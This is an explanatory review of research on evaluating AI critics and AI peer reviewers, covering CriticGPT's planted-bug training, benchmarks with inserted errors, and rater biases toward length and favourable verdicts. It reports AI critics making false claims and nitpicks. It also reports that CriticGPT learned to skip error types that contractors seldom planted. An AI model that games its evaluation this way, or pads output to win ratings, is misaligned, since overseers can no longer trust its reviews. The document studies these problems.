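The researchers hired contractors from the pool that helped to train ChatGPT. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took code that ChatGPT had written for real users, added subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had just caught it in a review. The researchers also asked them to test each bug on an AI critic, and to think of a trickier one if the critic caught it in all three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to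 find, both for the critics and for the research team. This step puts the models at a disadvantage, because the contractors chose the bugs partly for being hard for a model to find.

Contractors then compared critiques of the altered code. They saw four at a time without knowing who had written them, along with the description of the planted bug. They gave each critique a rating from 1 to 7 on six questions:

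- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem (a false claim)?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the others?

For the overall rating, the researchers told contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. The separate questions let the researchers see whether a critique did well because it found the bug or for some other reason. They are less informative about how bad a critique was, because a critique with one false claim and one with six would both get a 7 on the question about fake problems.

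For comparison, other contractors wrote critiques without help. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each, and could run the code and look things up. No contractor graded their own critiques in these comparisons, which was sensible because contractors who did so during training tended to rate themselves too highly.

The study used code with planted bugs and code with natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a person had already spotted during routine work. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT both found many more of the planted bugs than the human critics did, and graders preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, CriticGPT's win rate was 62.8% against human critics and 62.7% against ordinary ChatGPT.

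After examining the human critiques, McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to people making fewer comments, then to their incomplete knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of some of the bugs. As in the medical journals, people seem to have done worse partly because they listed few problems.

The models' critiques also contained far more nitpicks and false claims than the human ones, although CriticGPT made fewer than ChatGPT. In one published example, CriticGPT correctly warned about the file-opening function described earlier, but it also complained that the function opened files only for reading, which "could create unintended vulnerabilities". The user had never asked for a function that writes to files.

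So graders preferred the critic with higher recall and lower precision. That may have been reasonable, because missing a serious bug usually does more harm than reading a needless comment, and graders were told to value both completeness and accuracy. But a win rate can mislead readers about accuracy. CriticGPT beat human critics in 63% of comparisons, even though its claims were less often correct.

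The planted-bug description probably pushed preferences in the same direction. Graders who had just read that the function returns the same list n times would look for that point in each critique and reward the critiques that made it, but they had to spot false claims without help.

### The trade-off between finds and false claims

McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick or a false claim. Models that made more false claims also tended to catch more bugs. A developer can therefore raise a critic's recall simply by making it less cautious.

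To control this trade-off, the researchers built a search procedure with the name Force Sampling Beam Search. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage that it quotes from the code, so a program can force it to make another comment by making it start another quotation. The search runs like this:

1. The program makes the critic start a quotation and generates four versions of a critique.
2. A reward model, trained on the contractors' overall rankings, scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
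3. The program makes the critic add another quotation and comment to each of these two, in four different ways, which produces eight new critiques.
4. It keeps the best two again and repeats the process until it has done four rounds.

That makes 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The program then chooses the one with the highest value of

final score = reward + m × number of quoted passages

The number m sets how much the search favours longer critiques. Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.5 and two quoted passages, while another has a reward of 1.0 and five quoted passages. If m is 0.1, their final scores are 1.7 and 1.5, so the short critique wins. If m is 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.5, and the long one wins. The two tie when m is about 0.17.

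McAleese and colleagues tried four values of m, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. The longer critiques covered more of the serious problems but also contained more false claims and nitpicks. The researchers chose an average of four passages as their standard, though they say they do not know which balance would be most useful for training chatbots. Finding out would have required training a separate chatbot with critiques from each setting, which was too expensive.

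Comparisons between critics need to account for how many comments each is set to make. If critic A finds 70% of planted errors and critic B finds 60%, B's developer may be able to close the gap quickly by asking B for more comments. A fair comparison would set both critics to make about the same number of false claims and then compare how many planted errors each finds, or plot errors found against false claims across each critic's full range of settings.

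Contractors working with CriticGPT balanced coverage against false claims and nitpicks better than the model did alone at any of the four settings. They started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, often leaving comments unchanged or deleting them, and less often adding new ones. On natural bugs, their critiques were much more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and contained fewer false claims and nitpicks than CriticGPT's at a similar level of coverage. The contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, rejecting some after checking them, and rarely found a bug the model had missed.

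Graders' overall preferences barely reflected this improvement. The teams had a win rate of 60.4% against people working alone, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT by itself, with overlapping margins of error. If graders had cared strongly about false claims, the teams should have had the higher win rate.

### Grading with and without the known bug

When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques, they agreed considerably more about which was better if the code had a planted bug they could refer to. They often disagreed when the critiques were of ordinary faulty ChatGPT code and they had no description of a known bug. Among the separate questions, they agreed most on whether a critique had caught the bug, and clearly less on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick.

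This pattern fits the idea that preferences depend on how easily graders can check the claims. Graders who have a description of the bug only need to check whether a critique mentions it, while those without one have to find the bugs themselves and decide which matter most. Higher agreement means that a comparison needs fewer graders to give a stable result. It does not prove that the grades are more accurate, because the description may draw every grader's attention to one bug and away from other real faults.

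McAleese and colleagues also trained critics using only comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse than the ones trained with planted bugs, on both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that graders' disagreements about unaltered code led to a poor reward model and therefore a poor critic. The evidence for the drop is weaker than for the main results, because they used GPT-4 as the grader and ran no human comparison.

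Another experiment tested whether critiques help people reach the right answer. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to difficult competition problems, one that passed the problem's automatic tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic gave them no significant help. A critic that wins preference comparisons on everyday code can thus fail to help significantly on harder code, where graders most need it. The researchers think the test was partly unfair to the critic, because they sampled a great many attempts to obtain the solutions but only one for each critique.

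### Tests of newer models

Most recent tests use scientific papers, and their results vary widely. Alongside the AAAI conference's pilot of AI reviews, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS by planting faults in the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance of published papers. The conference's system worked through each paper in several stages, ran code to check calculations, searched the web and criticized its own draft review. It found substantially more of the faults than the same kind of model did when simply asked for a review.

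Part of that lead may arise because the system's five main stages look for problems in the same five areas as the benchmark. A benchmark built by other researchers, with different categories, would be a stronger check. The planted-error results do agree with the conference's survey on one point, since respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones for identifying technical errors.

Other tests compare several models. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Two proprietary and two open-weight models reviewed the articles.

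In an October 2026 preprint, Brian and colleagues tested 15 models on clinical trial papers (summarized for a Russian science magazine in Гоменюк, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*). They reused the manuscripts from Schroter's study of 607 reviewers. Because the models might have been trained on those papers, the researchers also planted the same 14 types of error in trials published in 2026. Two Claude models, which were not told who had written each review, graded all the reviews against a fixed answer key.

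| Test | Works | Weakest critic found | Strongest critic found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 10 psychology papers | 30% | 71% |
| Hamroun | 200 articles from leading journals | 17.0% | 60.5% |
| Brian and colleagues | Clinical trial papers | 53% | 99% |

Claude Opus 5.5 found 99% of serious errors. Human reviewers found about 27%. Even the weakest model in that study found nearly twice as many errors as people did. The gap is too large to dismiss, but some of it probably arises because Schroter's reviewers could stop after one fatal flaw, while a model faces no penalty for listing every error it finds.

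The rates in the table can't be used to rank the critics, because the models, instructions and planted errors all differ between tests. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) shows how much the choice of errors matters. It covers 177 planted errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers, at several levels of severity. Claude Opus 4.7, given a paper and no further tools, found 9.3% of one type of error and 55.8% of another, so a different mix of errors could make it look poor or respectable. The best systems found 57 to 73% of even the subtle errors. Two open models trained to review machine learning papers found less than 3% of the errors in that field, and missed nearly all of the blatant ones.

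Reasoning errors may be especially hard for critics to catch, because a critic has to follow the argument to find them, while it can catch a wrong number by comparing two passages. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) compared automatic reviews of papers with and without logical flaws, such as claims that do not fit the results. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

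Different critics also miss different errors. When Litvak pooled the output of every system, the number of planted errors found rose from 71 to 93. The gain is real, but its size needs careful interpretation, because adding a critic can never lower this count and Litvak did not measure the false claims that pooling can also add. Pooling is also less useful when models vote on whether a claim is true. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine model judges that shared so many mistakes that it was worth about two independent votes.

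### How planted errors differ from natural ones

People plant errors that they can think of, describe and fit into a few lines, but natural errors aren't limited in this way. A bug may arise from how several files work together, and a paper may be wrong because its authors never considered an alternative explanation. McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code and did not study bugs spread across many lines.

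In a comparison of the two sets of bugs, the planted ones were more severe on average and harder for people to find. But the natural set was also biased, because it contained only bugs that somebody had already noticed. Neither set covered natural bugs that people usually miss, where an AI critic would be most valuable.

One of their experiments comes closer to that case. They ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged,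 and its critique may have swayed the reviewer. Still, the result suggests that skills learned on planted bugs carried over to some natural errors.

Before the researchers added the search procedure, CriticGPT did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned in training to leave out many types of error that contractors seldom planted. A developer who tests a critic only with planted errors would not notice these omissions.

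Critics also have trouble noticing what a work leaves out. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and he had made all seven by deleting information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. A critic can see a wrong sample size in the text, but it will notice a missing count of patients who dropped out only if it knows the paper should include one.

Withdrawn papers are a source of natural errors. *Beyond Imitation* describes two projects that started from a collection of withdrawn papers and kept only those with at least one clear error. Like planted errors, these errors are not typical, because somebody caught them and they were serious enough to get a paper withdrawn.

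### Counting false claims as well

Counting the planted errors a critic finds does not penalize false claims. Suppose two critics each review 10 papers with 10 planted errors per paper. Critic C makes 100 comments and finds 60 errors. Critic D makes 1,000 comments and finds 70. D has higher recall, but its readers have to go through 930 other comments, which may include real faults, nitpicks and false claims.

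In journals, that burden falls on authors. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that spotting deliberate errors in clinical trials has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences, where authors must answer every comment. He describes an AI review of one paper with more than 30 bullet points. Brian and colleagues' detection rates do not resolve this objection, because a critic could catch 99% of the errors with either a short list of comments or a very long one.

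Testing critics on unaltered papers as well helps measure how often they raise false alarms. Hamroun's four models also reviewed the 200 articles as published, and 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The rate ranged from 17.5% to 100% across models. Hamroun treats these recommendations as false alarms because the articles had already passed review at demanding journals. That is a little harsh, since published articles have faults too and a recommendation is not a specific claim that someone can check. But if a model recommends major revision for every article, its recommendations don't help an editor choose between them, however many planted flaws it finds.

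Testing a critic on unaltered copies can also expose lucky guesses. Suppose a critic writes "the method of assigning patients may be biased" about 70% of papers with a planted bias, an apparent recall of 70%. If it writes the same sentence about 60% of the copies without the planted bias, most of those finds are just a stock phrase. The difference, 10 percentage points, is a better estimate of how often the critic responded to the planted error.

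Someone with enough knowledge has to judge whether each remaining comment is correct and whether it matters, as the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study did. Checking only a random sample reduces the work. For critic D, checking 100 of the 930 other comments at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours and estimate the share of false claims to within about 10 percentage points.

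## Asking authors, reviewers and editors to rate whole critiques

Checking every comment in a critique takes hours of expert time, so journals and conferences often ask someone to rate the whole critique instead. For a peer review, this can be the paper's authors, the other reviewers or the editor. They know different amounts about the paper, and some have a stake in what the review says.

### What each rater knows

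Authors know the work best, so they can quickly see when a reviewer has misread a table or asked for an experiment they have already run. But they also want the paper accepted, and they have to carry out the reviewer's requests. Fellow reviewers have read the paper and gain less from its success, but they have formed their own opinions and may prefer a review that agrees with them.

Editors see many reviews and know what their journal needs, but they often have not read the paper closely enough to check a technical claim. Li raises this objection to a 2026 study by King and Worthington, who asked former editors to choose between human and AI reviews. Outside experts have no stake in the paper, but they must read it before they can judge a review of it.

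In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) recruited all four kinds of rater at the NeurIPS 2022 conference. With the reviewed paper at hand, 7,740 volunteers gave 24,638 ratings of 9,870 reviews. They rated each review's overall quality from 1 to 7, and used a five-point scale to rate the reviewer's understanding of the paper and the review's coverage, support for its judgments and constructiveness.

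### How a review's verdict affects its rating

Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. That alone does not prove bias, because the favourable reviews might really have been better. However, the other three groups showed no strong trend of this kind. For a stricter test, Goldberg and colleagues looked for pairs of reviews that met these conditions:

- The same author rated both reviews of the same paper, and one review recommended acceptance while the other recommended rejection.
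- The longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one.
- At least two people other than the authors rated each review, and their average ratings of the two were within one point of each other.

This left 418 pairs. The researchers calculated τ, which amounts to a win rate for the accepting reviews. Without bias, τ should be close to 0.5, but it was 0.82. Authors rated the accepting reviews an average of 1.41 points higher on the seven-point scale.

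Authors still rated accepting reviews higher when asked more specific questions. On five-point scales, the gap was 1.28 points for support, 1.15 for constructiveness, 1.12 for understanding and 0.97 for coverage. Authors who resent a verdict seem to mark the review down on every scale, even the one for how much of the paper it covers.

Some of the gap may be deserved, because authors can notice misreadings that outsiders miss, and rejecting reviews may contain more of them. The matching also allowed the non-authors' ratings to differ by up to a point. But even if every accepting review had been a full point better, about 0.4 points of the gap would remain unexplained.

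Authors also varied more in how generously they rated. Goldberg and colleagues modelled each rating as the sum of the review's quality, the rater's general leniency and random variation. Among authors, the variance in leniency was 0.78 times the variance in quality, compared with 0.43 to 0.46 times for the other groups. Scores from different authors are therefore harder to compare.

### The AAAI survey

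In the AAAI conference's pilot, each of the 22,977 papers had at least two human reviews and a labelled AI review with no score or recommendation. Biswas and colleagues attached an optional questionnaire to every review, AI or human, and received 5,834 responses.

| Respondents | Responses about AI reviews | Responses about human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
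| Senior committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 2,009 | 3,825 |

Respondents rated how much they agreed with statements about the review, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Average answers were better for AI reviews than for human reviews on six of the nine statements compared, and worse on the other three. All nine differences were statistically significant.

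| Statement about the review | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | 0.54 better |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | 0.49 better |
| Was thorough | 0.48 better |
| Overemphasized minor issues | 0.38 worse |
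| Made technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

The AI reviews did better on the ninth criterion, but by a smaller margin than on the other five where they had an advantage. The largest difference, 0.67, is two thirds of the step from "neutral" to "agree".

These differences come from a small and self-selected group. The 575 responses from authors about AI reviews cover at most 2.5% of the papers, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. The mix of respondents also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews.

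This difference in mix can create a gap by itself. Suppose authors rated every review 0 and everyone else rated every review 1. The AI reviews would then average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even though neither group preferred either kind. If authors were the more generous group, the human reviews would have the higher average. Biswas and colleagues also compared the answers of authors and committee members separately, which avoids this problem, and found consistently larger differences among authors. The combined figures in the table are therefore best read as rough estimates of the differences.

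### Finding more errors while making more errors

The questionnaire had two statements about technical accuracy. Participants rated the AI reviews better on finding errors in the paper under review but worse on making errors themselves. The study's abstract mentions only that participants preferred the AI reviews on technical accuracy.

An author could reasonably agree that the same AI review "accurately identified technical errors" and "made technical errors", because a critic that makes more claims tends to find more errors and also to make more false claims, as in the CriticGPT study.

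Subtracting 0.22 from 0.67 would not give a net score for accuracy, because respondents rated how strongly they agreed with a statement rather than counting errors. They could also report only the errors they recognized, and a false claim that fooled them would have raised the AI review's rating for finding errors.

Answers to the other questions were similarly mixed. Among all respondents, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among reviewers and other committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

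Authors were almost evenly split on whether the AI review raised important points that the human reviews had left out (34.4% agreed and 37.6% disagreed). Yet respondents rated AI reviews clearly higher than human reviews for raising points they had not considered. The word "important" may account for much of this difference, since a point can be new to an author without mattering much.

The written comments support that reading. Biswas and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort 320 usable comments by theme. The most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Other common complaints were nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and misreadings, and a shallow grasp of particular fields. Several of these faults came with the thoroughness that people praised. One author called the review impressively thorough but said it sometimes "leaned toward exhaustive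 checklists" instead of picking out the most important issues.

Biswas and colleagues say that output limits would easily solve the problem of length. A limit would help with nitpicking only if the system dropped minor points and kept serious ones, and respondents said it had trouble telling the two apart. There is some reason for optimism, since the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study did well on significance despite a tight limit.

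### Whether verdicts tilted the AAAI comparison

Human reviewers at AAAI scored papers, while the AI reviews included no verdict. If authors punish reviewers for rejecting their papers, this would have lowered the ratings of many human reviews without affecting the AI reviews in the same way. The timing may have made this worse, because authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase received the questionnaire with the decision.

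Goldberg and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Suppose that 70% of the human reviews recommended rejection, and that authors rate such reviews one point lower than accepting ones on a five-point scale (close to the gap for coverage). The effect then depends on how authors treat a review without a verdict:

- If they rate it halfway between an accepting and a rejecting review, the human reviews lose 0.2 points relative to the AI review.
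- If they rate it as generously as an accepting review, the human reviews lose 0.7 points.

The AI reviews led by 0.48 on thoroughness among all respondents. Under these assumptions, the bias could explain less than half of a lead that size or all of it. The bias could also be smaller than either estimate, because a long list of weaknesses may feel like a rejection even without a score.

Biswas and colleagues split authors' ratings of thoroughness by whether the conference had accepted the paper. If resentment over rejections explained the AI reviews' whole lead, that lead should have shrunk or disappeared among accepted papers, whose human reviews were presumably more favourable. Authors still rated the AI reviews as more thorough, whether their papers had been accepted or rejected. Ratings of the human reviews were also more spread out in both groups, which makes sense because thousands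 of people wrote them, while a single system wrote all the AI reviews.

The check makes it unlikely that verdicts alone produced the lead for thoroughness. But it does not cover the other eight criteria, and accepted papers can have received a hostile review or two. Length probably also helps a review score well on thoroughness, as Goldberg and colleagues found in a separate trial where they padded reviews with useless text.

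The committee members' answers are a better guide, because raters other than authors showed no strong preference for favourable reviews at NeurIPS. Committee members rated AI and human reviews more similarly than authors did, as expected if that preference had inflated the authors' ratings. The gap could also arise because authors are quicker to recognize a correct technical criticism of their own work.

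### Surveys in which human reviews came out ahead

*How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026) reports the opposite result from authors in the life sciences. These authors had already received human reviews through Review Commons, a service that reviews papers before they go to a journal, and then received an AI review of the same paper from a tool called qed. Of these authors, 109 rated both kinds of review from 0 to 5 on seven qualities. They rated the human reviews higher for being critical, detailed, constructive, insightful and based on evidence, and rated the two about equally for clarity and politeness.

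Review Commons does not accept or reject papers, so resentment over a rejection should have affected the ratings less. Two of the study's three authors founded qed, which makes a result against their product more believable, although the third runs Review Commons. As at AAAI, the raters knew which review came from AI.

AI was less likely to win this comparison than the one at AAAI, because each AI review was compared with the combined comments of typically three people. Suppose each human reviewer independently notices 40% of a paper's faults. Three together would notice 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. An AI reviewer that noticed 60% would beat each of them but lose to the group. The two studies also used different AI systems in different fields, so their results can both be right.

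*To Trust or Not to Trust* (Leblanc and Picek, 2026) surveyed authors at two small computer science venues and received 56 responses about 40 papers. Of the respondents, 83.9% found the AI review useful, and 82.1% used at least some of it when preparing the final version. But 53.3% at one venue and 61.5% at the other trusted it less than the human reviews. About half reported minor inaccuracies, and 16.1% reported comments that were clearly wrong, misleading or irrelevant.

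Author-outcome bias probably worked against the AI reviews here. Since 82.1% of respondents had used the AI comments in a final version, at least that share had a paper to publish, and their human reviews were probably favourable overall. The researchers had also told the models to be demanding, and at one venue told them to act more like "Reviewer 2", academic slang for an unreasonably harsh reviewer. One author at the other venue reported two accepts and a weak accept from people but an average of weak reject from ChatGPT, and complained that it had hugely amplified limitations the paper already admitted. The complaint may well be fair, but an author who simply disliked the verdict would say the same.

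These answers also show why a high usefulness rating is weak evidence of accuracy. An author can ignore eight bad comments, use two good ones and truthfully call the review useful.

### Satisfaction without a comparison

The same problem affects a survey from the machine learning conference ICML. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe a Google tool that gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline. Of 869 respondents, 92.1% said they would use it again, 73.3% called the feedback very or mostly helpful, and 1.6% found it useless.

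The respondents had chosen to try the tool and did not compare it with a human review. Google researchers and the conference's program chairs ran the programme and wrote the report. The figures show that many authors wanted this kind of help, but not that the tool's comments were more accurate than a colleague's would have been.

Authors' reports of what they did with the feedback are more informative than their general satisfaction. Among authors whose papers had theory, 35.4% said the tool found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and among authors whose papers had experimental results, 31% said the feedback prompted them to run new experiments. Few people would do that much work on a comment they thought was wrong. But some of those experiments may have been unnecessary, and these figures don't measure how many false claims authors had to read to find the useful comments.

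### Ratings by journal editors

Editors have less reason than authors to resent a harsh review, and researchers can hide the source of each review from them. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, studied reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of which it had eventually accepted. Two people rewrote 41 AI reviews and 77 human ones in a common format, removing bullet points, standard headings and other signs of AI writing. Two experienced editors then rated each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities without knowing who had written it.

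The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14, compared with 11.4 for the human reviews. One of their largest leads was on precision (1.90 against 1.44), which the researchers defined as both "specificity and accuracy". A detailed false claim could therefore score well if an editor did not recognize it as false. The methods section describes giving the editors the rewritten reviews but does not mention the manuscripts. Without a manuscript, an editor can judge whether a criticism is specific but will often have to guess whether it is right.

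Hiding the source was an improvement over the author surveys, though some features of AI writing may have survived the rewriting. The researchers do not report making the reviews equally long. There were also only two editors, and no one measured how well they agreed, so the averages could reflect one editor's taste.

Zancanaro and colleagues also compared the reviews' recommendations with the journal's final decisions. The AI recommendation matched in 27 of 40 cases (67.5%), and the majority recommendation of the human reviewers matched in 23 of the 32 cases without a tied vote (71.9%). Both rates are modest, because half the papers were accepted, so always recommending acceptance would have matched 50% of the time. The human reviewers had an advantage, because the editors who made the decisions had read their reviews.

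Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok were less favourable in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*. They consider AI useful for catching basic errors but lacking in insight, critical judgment and awareness of context. Their disagreement with the cardiology study may be partly about what to measure. None of Zancanaro and colleagues' seven qualities directly covered insight, whereas Lemberger and colleagues asked about it and found that authors rated human reviews higher. A clear, balanced and specific review can score well on the cardiology scale even if the reviewer missed that the study addressed the wrong question.

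### When authors must answer every comment

Many journals require authors to reply to each comment, but Li found no study that tested AI reviews under that condition. This is his main objection, and it applies to all of these studies. The AAAI authors could respond to the AI review without addressing every point, and the authors in Lemberger and colleagues' study received the AI review after the human reviews, when it could no longer affect their papers.

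Minor comments take more of an author's time when the author has to reply to them. Suppose a review contains five useful comments and 25 minor ones. An author who is free to ignore comments might spend a minute on each, or half an hour in total. If each comment needs a reply that takes 20 minutes, the same review takes ten hours, more than eight of them spent on minor comments. Ratings from authors who don't have to reply may therefore make long AI reviews look better than they would in ordinary use.

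One reply to Li is that authors would favour whichever review required less work. A demanding review that exposed a fatal flaw could then get a lower rating than a short, friendly one that missed it. Li accepts that this could distort the results, but he considers a long review that misses the central scientific issues far worse. That view is reasonable, but it does not show that authors would rate the better review higher. He also concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not find AI reviews better than human ones, which fits Lemberger and colleagues' results but not the AAAI survey.

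An experiment could separate the effect of having to reply from the effect of comment quality on authors' ratings. A journal could give authors AI and human reviews, require a random half of the authors to answer every comment, and ask outside experts to mark which comments were correct and important. If having to reply lowered ratings mainly for reviews full of nitpicks, that would support Li's concern. If it lowered ratings just as much for reviews full of correct and serious criticisms, the authors would be reacting to the amount of work.

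## Testing whether raters reward length, confidence and nitpicking

A critique that finds more faults is usually longer, and it may also sound more confident and contain more small complaints. Surveys like the one at AAAI therefore cannot show why people rate one critique above another. A researcher can test one feature at a time by rewriting a critique to change only that feature, then comparing the ratings of the two versions.

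### Why a correlation with length proves little

At the computer vision conference CVPR in 2012, authors tended to rate longer reviews as slightly more helpful. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this could be because authors like length for its own sake or because longer reviews contain more useful criticism.

Suppose each correct criticism takes 50 words to explain, and a rater gives one point per correct criticism and ignores everything else. The ratings will correlate perfectly with length, even though the rater has no length bias.

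In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges scored written answers against a list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones usually scored higher because they met more of the criteria, with typical correlations between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74. But the answers came from two models, one of which wrote about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, and their average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). The wordier model didn't score higher overall because it met about as many criteria as the other.

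### The padded reviews at NeurIPS

Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomized trial alongside their survey of review ratings at NeurIPS 2022. They chose ten papers and picked one review of each at random. They wrote a longer version of each review by hand, trying not to add any information. They copied the paper's abstract into the review, repeated the summary in other sections, turned section headings into introductory sentences and wrote out the answers to the form's multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

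The raters were 458 people who had reviewed or handled other papers at the conference and knew the subject area. Each received one of the ten papers with either the original or the padded review, chosen at random. Nobody told them that the trial was about length. Each version of each review got about 23 ratings.

The researchers again calculated τ, here the chance that a rating of the long version exceeds a rating of the short one, counting ties as half.

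Suppose two raters give the long version of a review 5 and 4, and two others give the short version 4 and 3. Pairing each long-version score with each short-version score makes four pairs. The long version scores higher in three and ties in one, which counts as half, so τ is 3.5/4, or 0.875. If length made no difference, τ would be close to 0.5.

| Question | τ | Padded minus original |
|---|---|---|
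| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.64 | 0.56 points |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | 0.71 | 0.83 points |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | 0.60 | 0.37 points |
| Support for its judgments (5-point scale) | 0.59 | 0.31 points |
| Understanding of the paper (5-point scale) | 0.57 | 0.25 points |

The padded reviews averaged 4.29 for overall quality, compared with 3.73 for the originals. All five differences were statistically significant. The largest was for coverage, meaning whether the review dealt with all the required aspects. Raters apparently took longer text as a sign that the reviewer had considered more.

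A gap of 0.56 points is large for this scale. In Goldberg and colleagues' statistical model of the main survey, the standard deviation of review quality (roughly, how far a typical review is from the average) was about 0.76 points. Useless text therefore raised a review's rating by nearly three quarters of a standard deviation.

Meta-reviewers, the more experienced group, were about as biased as ordinary reviewers (τ = 0.61 compared with 0.65), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

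The trial is the best evidence that expert raters reward length itself, but it covers only ten reviews, all roughly tripled in length. A critique that is only 20% longer than another may gain much less. The raters had not reviewed these papers themselves, and their ratings had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than an editor would. Each rater also saw only one version, whereas a grader comparing two critiques side by side might notice that the longer one makes the same points in three times as many words.

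### Reversing which answer is longer

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge AI-written legal documents. An AI model answered 30 legal tasks, with instructions asking for excellent, good or intermediate analysis. When lawyers compared answers directly, they preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers against an expert's list of criteria, the one with the higher intended quality scored higher only 54.2% of the time (counting ties as half). The median evaluation took 4.7 minutes with the criteria and 1.9 minutes with direct comparison.

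This result is weaker support for preference comparisons than it looks, because the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. A lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have done far better than the real lawyers did.

The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again, with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent answer by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the rewrite was 2,000 words. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

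A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length (L) and a part that does not (Q), both in percentage points:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 13.3, and then Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the excellent answers' advantage was associated with their length. This estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 43% to 94%.

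Yang and colleagues rightly do not call all of this bias, because the extra words in the rewritten answers, unlike the padding at NeurIPS, may have contained useful legal analysis. The experiment shows that lawyers' preferences depended heavily on something that came with length, but not how much of that was useful. It also shows that preference comparisons had less of an advantage over scoring by criteria than it appeared, because part of that advantage came from a link between quality and length that the researchers had accidentally built into the answers.

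In the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made little difference. The better answer won 64% of the time when the lengths were closest and 66% when they were furthest apart. Lawyers may have responded to which answer was longer, with little regard for how much longer it was. If so, cutting a critique from twice its rival's length to 1.3 times would not remove the problem.

### What chatbot users and doctors prefer

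Two other 2026 studies analysed existing ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 29,347 chatbot answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest link with ratings when several models answered the same prompt. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote the answer. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative.

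The chatbots date from 2023 and their answers were short, with a median of 57 words, so more detail may often have been useful. In written feedback, people also asked for longer answers more often than for shorter ones. The study therefore does not prove that people were wrong to favour length, and its results may not carry over to critiques of several hundred words.

In this study, the relative importance people said they placed on factual accuracy, helpfulness and five other qualities barely predicted how strongly their ratings followed length. Their specific requests were more informative, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. A researcher who wants to know whether raters favour long critiques should ask about length directly or, better, test it.

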